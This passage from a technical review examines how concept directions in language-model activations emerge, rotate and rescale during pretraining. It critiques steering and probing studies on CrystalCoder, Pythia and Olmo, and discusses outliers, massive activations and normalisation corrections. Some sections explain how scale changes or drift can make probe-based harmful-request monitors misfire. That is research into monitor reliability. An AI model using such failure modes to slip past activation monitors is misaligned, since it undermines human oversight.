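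She and her colleagues used CrystalCoder checkpoints 15,000 steps apart. They briefly fine-tuned each on dialogue because the base models didn't give usable replies. One, for example, responded to an insult with news of a band's latest album. They then had GPT-4 write 1,500 short scenarios for six emotions: anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. For each target emotion, they paired scenarios that evoke it with scenarios that evoke another, and ended each prompt by asking for the target emotion's intensity.

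For each pair, they subtracted one last-token activation from the other. They normalised these differences and took the first principal component as the emotion's direction v at that layer. They call this procedure the Intervention Detector. Its score for a held-out prompt is the projection h · v. To steer, they added v to the top ten layers and asked ChatGPT to rate the emotion in the reply. The example of a 10 was a steered reply from CrystalChat, the fully fine-tuned version of the final checkpoint.

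Adding the anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of pretraining. The anger scores followed a similar course to the steering effect for anger. They looked like noise at every layer before 48% of training and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68%.

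Around the time steering began to work, the cosine similarity between the layer-28 vectors of different checkpoints dropped suddenly. Emotions that became steerable earlier tended to show the drop earlier. She et al. treat this drop as a possible early signal of steerability.

They ran a second experiment on multiple-choice questions, using directions that contrast correct and incorrect answers. Steering at first reduced accuracy and later increased it. The table shows when steered accuracy overtook unsteered accuracy. It also shows when the score jumped most between neighbouring layers, which they propose as another signal.

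| Dataset | Largest jump in the score | Steering improves accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OBQA (elementary science facts) | 63% of training | 65% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 93% | 90% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 99% | 99% |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 100% | 98% |

The two columns agree closely, but the values for three of the four datasets fall in the last tenth of training, where they cannot differ by much. For RACE and ARC Easy, the supposed signal appears after steering has started to work.

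### What else could produce the sudden onset

The first confound is the dialogue fine-tuning. Each checkpoint was fine-tuned before its response to steering was measured, and a later checkpoint may learn more about holding a conversation from the same data. She and colleagues partly address this by showing that prompting could make CrystalCoder express anger at an earlier checkpoint than the anger vector could. However, general ability also improved at about the time the vector began to work. Without fine-tuning, accuracy on ARC Challenge stayed between 41% and 43% from 28% to 70% of training, then reached 46% at 78%.

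Fine-tuning can also rotate the directions, as instruction tuning did in Olmo 3. The cosines compare fine-tuned copies, so part of the change between two checkpoints could come from differences in how they responded to fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning is unclear too. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* describes one pass over a tenth of the dialogue data, which would be about 46 million tokens, but the settings it lists come to only about half a million (260 iterations of four 512-token sequences each).

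As a control, She and colleagues raised and lowered the fine-tuning learning rate tenfold and concluded that the rise in scores came from pretraining. But this control covers the multiple-choice scores, not the replies to emotional steering. A cleaner test would skip the fine-tuning and measure how the emotion vector changes the probabilities of angry and calm words in each base checkpoint.

The cosine drop is harder to interpret for a more serious reason, which is that the direction is a principal component. Its sign is arbitrary because v and −v describe the same axis. If the software returns v at one checkpoint and −v at the next, the cosine falls to −1 even though the axis has not changed, and adding the flipped vector steers the model away from anger.

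The order of the components can also change. Suppose the paired differences vary along two perpendicular axes, one for emotion and one for the length of the scenario. The variance along the length axis stays at 3.5, while the variance along the emotion axis grows by 1 at each checkpoint, from 1 at the first to 5 at the fifth. The first component is then the length axis at the first three checkpoints and the emotion axis at the last two. Between the third and fourth checkpoints, the cosine between the first components is 0 and steering starts to work, although neither axis has turned.

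This example reproduces both the sudden onset and the cosine drop, and the study contains evidence for the example's main assumption. Early in pretraining, the first component explained about as much variance as the other leading components, and it became dominant only later. When components explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the activations can alter which one comes first.

The normalisation may also be a problem, because standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean before finding the axis of greatest variance. Here, the mean of the paired differences is the difference of means, so subtracting it would remove the most obvious candidate for the emotion direction. Randomly reversing half the pairs avoids this, but She and colleagues don't describe doing so.

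They also don't describe a way to align signs or match components between checkpoints. They repeated the emotion scores with five random seeds, which guards against an unlucky choice of prompts but not against a systematic change in the order of components. They report that mean-difference vectors can give similar score patterns, but leave the effect on steering to future work. Repeating the steering and cosine measurements with mean-difference vectors would be the most direct check, since these have a fixed sign and aren't selected from a ranked set of components.

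*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* also gives a uniform steering strength of 40 in one place and about 10 for CrystalCoder in another. A strength of 40 is 10% of an activation's length if that length is 400, but 50% if it is 80. Without the activation lengths at each checkpoint, we can't rule out that an apparent onset partly reflects a change in those lengths. The rise in steerability is therefore better supported than its timing at the 68% mark, and the cosine drop is weak evidence that an emotion direction rotated at that point.

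### Bindings in Pythia

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) avoids dialogue fine-tuning by giving the model a task with a one-word answer. The prompt contains several bindings, each of which assigns an action to a person or thing, such as "pilot: sweep" or "baker: paint". After a block of distractor text, the model has to name the action assigned to one of them. The pairs are random and change on every trial, so the model has to take the answer from the prompt. With six pairs, choosing one of the listed actions at random would be right 16.7% of the time.

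Probes were trained to decode the correct action at a fixed middle layer, and their accuracy was tracked over pretraining. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if accuracy rises at every successive checkpoint.

| Pythia model | Checkpoints | Rank correlation of accuracy with training step | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | Near the 16.7% baseline |
| 410M | 10 | 0.47 | Near the 16.7% baseline |
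| 1B | 14 | 0.89 | Well above it |
| 1.4B | 7 | 1.00 | Well above it |
| 6.9B | 7 | 0.96 | Well above it |

The three larger models end with similar accuracies, between 65% and 71%. The study leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because some of its published checkpoints contain duplicate weights.

When a probe gives the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, the later layers may still have kept the information, because the overall pattern of the logits can identify the right answer even when another word has the highest score. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this in the 1.4-billion-parameter model by training one decoder on the final activation and another on the logits of the 25 possible actions. On the final checkpoint's errors, the activation decoder did no better than the logit decoder, although 20 training examples per action make this a weak test.

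The steering method comes from *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026). When the probe's answer differs from the model's, the method pushes the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, by half the activation's length. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this repaired 1.9% of the failures at the start of the series and 66.8% at the end. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 15.8% to 51.1%.

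Steering can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. At step 8,000, it lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%, but at the last checkpoint it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. Probe-guided steering had become useful by then, but the improvement could be due to changes in the model, the direction or the probe's choice of answer.

### Steering towards the known answer

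An oracle control separates out the choice of answer by using the correct answer as the target instead of the probe's, with all else unchanged. Ravulapalli and Chadha report the following shares of repaired failures, with a random direction of equal length for comparison. The probe-guided rates differ slightly from the figures above.

| Model | Step | Failures | Correct answer as target | Probe's answer as target | Random direction |
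|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| 6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| 6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| 6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

At step 8,000, less than 6% of the way through training, the oracle edit repaired 239 of the smaller model's 298 failures, while the probe-guided edit repaired 56. The two edits are identical whenever the probe has the right answer, so the gap of 183 repairs means the probe chose a wrong target on at least 183 failures (61%). By the end of training, the same calculation gives a minimum of 67 wrong targets in 271 failures (25%).

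These are minimum figures, so they cannot prove that the choice of target improved, but another set of trials in the same model suggests that it did. The probe was right on 74 of 321 model errors at step 8,000 (23%) and on 225 of 272 at the end (83%). The oracle's success rate meanwhile rose only from 80% to 89%, so better targets probably explain most of the later gain from probe-guided steering in this model. In the larger model, the oracle's rate nearly doubled after step 8,000, so better targets cannot explain as much of the gain.

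The oracle results don't show what changed before step 8,000. The oracle uses the correct answer, but its steering direction still comes from the probe's weights, which may be mostly noise at step 1,000. Its 3% success rate at that step could mean that the later layers don't yet respond to bindings, or that they would respond to a direction that hasn't been found. The chosen layer also differs between checkpoints.

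Steering can be weak in a finished model even with the right target. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that steering with this oracle target repaired 18% of failures in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and every failure in the most responsive model.

### Frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tracked bindings after pretraining, in a version of Olmo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning to write code. They compared a probe frozen at the base model with one refitted at each step.

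| Probe | Accuracy at the base model | Accuracy at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 |
| Refitted | 0.864 | 0.792 |

The frozen probe lost 0.150 in accuracy and the refitted one lost 0.072, so not refitting the old probe made it 0.078 less accurate at the last step. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution against using these figures to separate the effect of rotation from that of lost information. The refitted probe could also have lost accuracy because the bindings were still present but harder for a linear classifier to read. In a harder test on the same training run, with ten pairs per prompt, they found no trend in the refitted probe's accuracy, so it is uncertain whether the bindings became less decodable at all.

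The model's accuracy without steering also fell in the ten-pair test, from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. Probe-guided steering recovered part of that loss, so a direction can remain usable while the model's unsteered accuracy declines.

### Does steerability come after decodability?

The CrystalCoder study can't show whether a concept becomes decodable before it becomes steerable, because it doesn't measure decodability separately. It uses the same principal component for scoring and steering, so a poor component would make a concept look both unreadable and unsteerable. The model could write angry text when prompted before it could be steered to do so, but this doesn't show that a probe could have decoded anger at that point.

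In the Pythia study, probe-guided steering cannot work until the concept is decodable, because the probe chooses the target. The oracle suggests that the model's ability to respond to steering may develop earlier. At step 8,000, the 1.4-billion-parameter model responded to most correct edits, although in a separate set of trials the probe found the right answer on only 23% of the model's errors. However, the probe's weights must have contained useful directions for the oracle to work, so steerability did not clearly come before decodability.

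An independent reanalysis in the same paper compared decodability with the model's unaided answers at every public checkpoint of that model. The estimated delay between the two was 0.061 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 15% more training steps, and its confidence interval includes zero. The probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so the test could have missed a longer delay. The test also measures when the model answers correctly, not when it responds to steering.

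A third study, *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), makes a stronger claim for a delay. It tested six Pythia sizes at eight checkpoints each. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onward, but steering along their weights was indistinguishable from steering in random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. Four of the other five results were negative and came from the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two such exceptions.

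Xun added a vector of length 1, whereas the binding study used one half as long as the activation, which would be 25 times larger for an activation of length 50. Xun's edit was still not negligible, because the typical component along the probe direction in the largest model was only 2.16 at the end of training. Xun also found no effect at other strengths. However, the near-perfect probes may have been detecting superficial differences between prompts. At step 1,000, the models' own answer scores had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.65 in the four sizes reported, and no result was reported for an untrained model.

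The CrystalCoder and binding studies therefore suggest only that a direction extracted from an early checkpoint often steers that checkpoint poorly, and that the same procedure works better at later checkpoints. They don't establish that a model's later layers generally start responding to a concept only some time after it becomes decodable. Testing for such a delay requires steering one checkpoint with directions from another. Pace and colleagues steered the finished Olmo 3 model with directions from earlier checkpoints, which keeps the later layers fixed and varies the direction. Adding directions from the end of training to early checkpoints would test whether the later layers at those checkpoints can already respond to the concept, provided the researcher first corrects for any rotation of the activation space.

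## How do changes in overall activation geometry move a direction?

Training changes the activations of all texts, not only those that involve a particular concept. Such an overall change can rotate a concept direction, or hide its rotation, even if the model represents the concept as before. In Olmo 3, the centres of the harmful and harmless prompts made their large jumps at the same time, which hints at this kind of change.

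Suppose that between checkpoints A and B every activation h becomes Mh + c, where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The constant cancels when we subtract one class mean from the other, so the difference of means δ becomes Mδ. If M just doubles every vector, δ doubles in length and keeps its direction. If M rotates the space, δ rotates with it. If M stretches some axes more than others, δ usually turns towards the axes stretched most.

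For example, stretching the second axis threefold changes δ from (1, 1) to (1, 3), a turn of 27°. If the clouds were round at A, the Fisher direction, which logistic regression approximates, turns 27° the other way, from (1, 1) to (1, 1/3), because it compensates for the larger values on the second axis. Both methods would show drift, although the classes are as easy to separate as before.

### Three phases of pretraining

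Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how unevenly activations spread at successive checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2. At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and recorded the last token's activation at the final layer. They then computed the eigenvalues σ_i of the covariance matrix, each of which is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular axes. RankMe, also called the effective rank, summarises them as

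RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

where p_i is the share of the variance on axis i. If four axes have equal variance and the rest have none, RankMe is 4. If one of the four holds 97% of the variance and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2. A companion measure is the exponent α in the power law

σ_i ∝ i^(−α)

With α = 1, the tenth axis has a tenth of the variance of the largest, and with α = 2 it has a hundredth. A low RankMe and a high α both mean that a few axes hold most of the variance.

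The training loss falls almost steadily, but these two measures go down and up again in three phases.

| Phase | When | Change in geometry | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmup | While the learning rate ramps up | Activations collapse onto a few axes | Repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | After warmup | RankMe grows two- to threefold and α falls | Predictions increasingly follow the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data |
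| Compression-seeking | After the expansion | RankMe falls and α rises | Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions |

The three-phase pattern appears in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in both OLMo-2 models studied. It also appears in intermediate layers. There may be more than three phases, since the effective rank of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 seems to expand and contract again late in training.

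Li and colleagues plot the phase boundaries but don't list the training steps, though other work on Pythia helps date the early changes. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same sharp drop, recovery and late decline in the effective dimension of Pythia-1.4B. It uses a different criterion to divide training into only two phases, with the boundary between steps 256 and 512. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds a transition in the middle-layer activations of Pythia-1B between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. Accuracy on a grammar test rises from near chance to above 90% over the same period. A direction from the first 1% of a Pythia run may therefore come from a space with a very different shape from that of later checkpoints.

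To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a simple linear model trained by gradient descent to predict classes. Each singular value of the activations grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the largest directions grow fastest. The model goes through all three phases if some classes are much more common than others and there are fewer dimensions than classes, as with the words of a language. It separates the common classes early and the rare ones later. By then it has no spare dimensions, so much of the new information goes into the dominant directions. The compression phase disappears if the classes are equally common or there are enough dimensions for all of them.

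If large language models behave similarly, a concept direction with components along both a dominant and a minor axis would turn towards the dominant one, like δ in the stretching example. But Li and colleagues did not track concept directions, and RankMe and α depend only on the eigenvalues, so the whole space could rotate by 90° without changing either. Conversely, the variance along one axis could grow tenfold without moving a direction that lies exactly along that axis. The phases of stretching and contraction therefore don't show when a given direction moves.

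A change in the axes that can dominate a plain cosine may also have little effect on what the model knows. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten axes from the final activations of Pythia-1B, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions, went from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.225, about the level of guessing.

The evidence for links to behaviour is weaker. Li and colleagues call these links primarily correlational, and almost anything that changes over a training run will correlate with accuracy. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports training 108 small OLMo-style models and finding that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into word scores, predicts performance but does not determine it.

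### Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

Anisotropy, the concentration of activations in a few directions, takes two forms. Activations may all share a large offset, which places them in a narrow cone from the origin, or they may vary much more along some axes than others. Researchers had described the cone in BERT and GPT-2 by 2019, and it is at least as pronounced in recent models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 base models at the layer where each model's languages overlap most, and found that the average cosine between the activations of random inputs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

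A difference of means cancels the common offset, so two concept directions need not also have a cosine of 0.99, but it doesn't remove uneven variance. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in, using a layer of Qwen3-8B where two axes hold 98% of the variance. Probes restricted to those two axes did no better than chance, while probes on the remaining dimensions were 96% to 99% accurate. A measure dominated by the high-variance axes would therefore have missed almost all of the information about language.

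Instruction tuning can also concentrate the variance in fewer axes or spread it across more. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, a multilingual model, 98% of the variance took 20 axes in the base model and 2 in the instruction-tuned version, although these counts come from different layers. Li and colleagues found the reverse in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning and fell only during reinforcement learning. A large rotation during supervised fine-tuning, as in Olmo 3, could therefore include a change in overall geometry, but these results don't show whether to expect the variance to concentrate or spread out.

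Sometimes a dominant axis coincides with a single coordinate, called an outlier dimension. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) count a coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 text fragments is among the top 1% of all activation values in the layer. They found between 4 and 38 outliers in the last layer of each of eight models. In five of the models, these coordinates push the output towards common words such as "the". Setting the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B to zero lowered its next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while setting 36 random coordinates to zero changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

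An outlier coordinate can make two directions look alike. For example, if the difference vectors are (10, 1, 0) at checkpoint A and (10, 0, 1) at checkpoint B, their dot product is 100 and their squared lengths are both 101, so their cosine is 0.99. Without the outlier coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. If the large coordinate reflects only that the harmful prompts in the sample tend to precede common words, the part of the vector specific to harm has turned by 90°, but the cosine between the full vectors is only 0.01 below that of identical directions.

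The opposite error, a cosine that is too low, occurs when the outlier moves to another coordinate. The vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of 0.01, but a cosine of 1 if we leave out the first two coordinates. Macocco and colleagues' counts for Pythia-12B suggest that such moves are common early in training.

| Step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, also outliers in the final model |
|---|---|---|
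| 500 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 |
| 143,000 (final) | 36 | 36 |

At step 4,000, fewer than a third of the outliers are also outliers in the final model. By step 64,000 most are, but 18 of the final model's outliers have yet to appear. These counts are for the last layer, and most of its outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, where researchers usually fit probes.

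### Massive activations and the first token

Massive activations are even larger, but they occur at only a few tokens, usually the first one or a punctuation mark. The usual definition, from 2024, is a single value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Massive activations typically arise in early layers and then persist in the residual stream, according to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026). The tokens that carry them often act as attention sinks, receiving much of the attention from later tokens despite containing little information.

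Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked massive activations in nine Pythia models during training. Untrained models have none. By the end of training, the largest activation is 2,350 times the median in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 times the median in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, this ratio keeps rising until the last step. In the shallowest and deepest layers, it usually peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines.

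*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that the three largest coordinates in Pythia-410M were already the largest by about step 4,000 and remained so. The sink token's activation still became more concentrated in these coordinates, whose share of its squared length grew from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at step 143,000.

A probe that uses only the last token of a prompt mostly avoids these values, but one that averages over all tokens may not. In Llama-3.2-3B, the activation at the first token is around 14 times as long as a typical one, according to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026). Every prompt starts with the same special token, so this activation is identical in all of them, but it cancels in a difference of means only if the prompts have the same number of tokens. If harmful prompts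 have 10 tokens and harmless ones 20, the first token contributes a tenth of its activation to one average and a twentieth to the other. The difference is a twentieth of that activation, or 0.7 times the length of a typical one, which could easily exceed the part due to harm. The resulting direction would then mostly reflect prompt length, and it would appear to turn during training as the first token's activation grows relative to the others.

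Massive activations also affect measured anisotropy. If one token in 25 has an activation 14 times as long as the others, always pointing the same way, that direction alone accounts for nearly 90% of the variance. Some reports of extreme anisotropy across all tokens may therefore be largely the result of a few unusual ones. An easy way to check is to measure anisotropy again without the first token.

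### Why a few coordinates become so large

Two explanations have the most support, one based on word frequency and one on the optimiser. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa to the very uneven token frequencies in their training data. Macocco and colleagues' results for newer models also point to frequency, but not to the same mechanism. With its outliers removed, BERT appeared to predict common words more often, while the newer models predicted them less often.

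Frequency doesn't explain why a dominant direction should line up with a coordinate. With plain gradient descent, rotating the coordinate system before training would produce the same model in rotated form. But the choice of coordinates matters with Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Adam divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 therefore takes about as large a step as one whose gradient is always 1.

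McClendon and colleagues measured the effect in Pythia. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, acts on the weights that produce the large coordinates with a strength of 0.01. The raw gradient opposes it with a strength of only about 0.0001, so with the raw gradient alone these coordinates would shrink. After Adam's division, the gradient term exceeds the decay. This explains how the large coordinates persist as a group, but McClendon and colleagues leave unresolved why some of them later collapse.

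Experiments with other optimisers support the explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that computes its averages in a rotated coordinate system, which nearly eliminated the outliers. According to a summary in *S2D* (2026), models trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent also have far weaker outliers. In 2025, Park and colleagues used a different optimiser to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and avoided the usual outliers. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) attributes anisotropy in token embeddings to Adam's squared-gradient average and reduces it by modifying that average.

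The two explanations are compatible. In the toy model of Li and colleagues, which is trained with plain gradient descent, uneven class frequencies and too few dimensions together concentrate the variance, but not along any particular coordinate. Adam could then explain why variance aligns with coordinates. None of these experiments varies both factors in a large model, so how much each contributes is uncertain. Pythia and OLMo-2 were both trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, so researchers who study drift in these models should expect outliers.

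### Changes of scale and the fixed threshold

The overall size of activations also changes during training. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, nearly all the larger coordinates at the sink token grew and then shrank. To find out why, they continued training from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the typical coordinate kept growing. With weight decay, it shrank by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined on schedule. The peak of the massive activation was also lower with stronger weight decay, scaling roughly as one over the square root of the decay coefficient.

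Activations can shrink while the weights that produce them grow. As the massive activation declined, the norm of its weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation per unit of weight norm fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the activation shrank by about 19%. A related measure in Pythia-1B also rises and then falls. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) compares the smallest singular value of the activations after the last block with that of the input embeddings. The ratio grows from about 12 at step 1 to 299 at step 50,000, then ends near 206.

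A uniform change of scale leaves every angle unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the cosine by the same factor. But it can still break a monitor that uses a fixed threshold. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 for harmless requests, a mean of 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. A threshold of 2.16 flags 1% of the harmless requests. Doubling the activations doubles the scores, and the same threshold then flags about 44% of the harmless requests.

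| Activations at the new checkpoint | Cosine with the old direction | AUROC | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.998 | 1% | 95% |
| Twice as large | 1 | 0.998 | 44% | Over 99% |
| Half as large | 1 | 0.998 | Under 0.1% | 0.4% |

A change in the size of activations may hardly affect the model itself. In Pythia and other models whose layers normalise their input before using it, the next computation depends far more on an activation's direction than on its size. A probe that reads the raw residual stream gets unnormalised activations, so a change in size can directly affect its output.

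Differences between unrelated models are larger still. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found activations 4.8 to 20.1 times as long in GPT-J and Pythia as at the corresponding layers of a Llama model. With scales this different, a threshold from one model is meaningless in another without rescaling. Dividing each activation by its own length puts them on the same scale, but a single outlier coordinate can account for most of that length. If the outlier doubles, all the other coordinates shrink to about half their previous size after the division, and the score of a probe that ignores the outlier shrinks with them.

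### Centring, standardising and whitening

Several corrections can remove global changes before a comparison. Let μ be the mean activation, s_i the standard deviation of coordinate i, and Σ the covariance matrix. The table shows each correction applied to the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), assuming uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1.

| Correction | Formula | Cosine after correction |
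|---|---|---|
| None | h | 0.99 |
| Centring | h − μ | 0.99 |
| Standardising | (h_i − μ_i) / s_i | 0.50 |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ) | 0.50 |
| Removing the outlier | Drop coordinate 1 | 0 |

The same two vectors are 8°, 60° or 90° apart depending on the correction, so a reported angle means little unless readers know which correction the study used.

Centring removes a shared offset, which is useful for comparing individual activations or keeping a threshold after a uniform shift, but it has no effect on a difference of means. It can also introduce a shift if the mix of texts changes. Suppose the class means are 4 apart along the concept direction, and half the texts used to compute the overall mean at checkpoint A are harmful, but only 10% of those at checkpoint B are. The overall means then differ by 1.6 along that direction even if the model is identical, and centring moves every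 score by that amount. The reference texts should therefore be the same at both checkpoints. Centring each class separately is worse because it removes the difference between the class means.

Standardising limits the influence of outlier coordinates. Using the earlier model's standard deviations for both models, as Tsatsos did, preserves real changes in spread, while using each model's own removes them. Either way, standardising enlarges coordinates that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise. It also rescales each coordinate separately, so it doesn't correct for a dominant axis that spans many coordinates. If the sample includes first tokens, their massive activations inflate s_i, and the affected coordinates shrink almost to zero at every other token.

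Whitening equalises the variance in all directions, not just along the coordinate axes. If the same invertible linear map M transforms every activation between two checkpoints, whitening each checkpoint with its own covariance matrix removes the stretching and leaves only a rotation or reflection, which Procrustes analysis can estimate. But whitening alone doesn't make the checkpoints comparable. Some versions also rotate the data onto its principal axes, whose order and signs can differ between checkpoints, and a cosine between directions from the two checkpoints is then meaningless.

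Noise is a bigger problem for whitening than for the other corrections. If the standard deviations are 1 and 0.01, whitening changes a difference of means of (4, 0.02) into (4, 2), so an error of 0.02 on a nearly constant axis turns the direction by 27°. Whitening also needs more texts than dimensions. With 500 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the result depends on how the researcher regularises it. General text can supply the missing samples if it resembles the prompts. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a language model trained further on time series lost only a little effective rank on time-series inputs, but its effective rank on text collapsed.

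*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that Mu and Viswanath proposed removing dominant directions from word vectors altogether in 2018, because the mean and the top few axes mostly encoded word frequency. Assuming that these directions are only a nuisance in language models is risky, given how much Pythia-12B relies on its outliers. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) likewise warns that forcing activations to spread evenly can destroy useful features. A researcher who does remove outliers should remove the same coordinates at both checkpoints, including any that are outliers at only one of them.

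Since every correction can distort the result, it is safest to check whether a finding holds under several of them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does this for a related question. It passes activations from one Pythia-1B checkpoint through the unembedding matrices of other checkpoints to find which matrix best predicts the next token. Aligning the matrices by mean, scale, row length or rotation never moved the best match by more than one checkpoint.

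### Comparing a concept with unrelated controls

Distinguishing a global change from one specific to the concept requires measuring how far other directions moved between the same two checkpoints, because no correction can do this by itself. A researcher could build directions for 99 properties unrelated to harm, such as verb tense, topic or whether a sentence contains a number, and measure how far each one turns. If harmfulness turns by 40° and the controls turn by 35° to 45°, there is no sign of a change specific to harmfulness. If the controls all turn by only 10° to 20°, harmfulness has moved much more than the other directions. If harmfulness were otherwise a typical member of the group, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of turning further than all 99 controls.

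That condition makes the choice of controls important. They need the same layer, token position and number of prompts as the concept, similar split-half reliability, and their own matched negative examples. They should ideally also lie along axes with about as much variance as the concept's. Random vectors can't serve as controls because a vector drawn without reference to the data has no counterpart at the second checkpoint.

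Directions can rotate by similar angles for different reasons, so the researcher should also apply a single map, fitted on general text as in the Procrustes test, to all the old directions. If the map brings the control directions close to their new positions but leaves the harmfulness direction 30° away, that remaining angle is the best evidence of concept-specific drift. If it leaves the controls 30° away as well, the map is too simple or poorly fitted, and the remaining angle isn't evidence that harmfulness in particular drifted.

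## Do directions change gradually or in sudden reorganisations?

A concept direction that ends training 60° from where it began could have turned a little at every step or nearly all at once. Steady drift is easier for probe users to handle, because refitting the probe on a schedule keeps the error small. A sudden reorganisation could make the probe useless from one checkpoint to the next. Several studies describe sudden changes during pretraining, often called "phase transitions", but most concern what the model can do or the first appearance of a feature, rather than the rotation of an existing direction.

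### What would count as sudden

To show that a change is sudden, a study needs several checkpoints close to it. Suppose a direction turns by 90° between steps 4,000 and 6,000. With checkpoints every 500 steps, the study would measure the direction at three intermediate angles. With checkpoints every 10,000 steps, it would find a single jump, and a turn that took 9,000 steps between the same two checkpoints would look identical.

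The measure also has to be continuous, because a threshold can make steady change look sudden. Suppose a model's average preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences rises steadily from −2 to 2 on a log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between sentence pairs. Accuracy, which counts only whether each preference is positive, goes from 2% to 98% while the average moves from −0.5 to 0.5, a quarter of its total rise. The cosine is continuous, but it still distorts the speed of a rotation. Turning from 0° to 10° lowers it by 0.015, while turning from 80° to 90° lowers it by 0.17, so a plot of the angle shows the speed more accurately.

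Finally, the change should recur in runs with other random seeds, because a single run may contain an unstable stretch of training unrelated to the concept.

Two recent studies give formulas for dating a change. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, define the break in a measure f as the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. This is roughly the point at which f accelerates most. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, look for the steepest rise on a logarithmic time scale. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they divide the increase in the measure by the increase in log step, and they date the event to the middle of the interval with the highest ratio.

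How sudden a change looks depends heavily on whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic. A rise between steps 500 and 2,000 takes up 1% of a Pythia run on a linear axis, but 12% on a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. Both formulas also return a date for almost any rising curve, however smooth, so finding a "break" does not prove that one exists.

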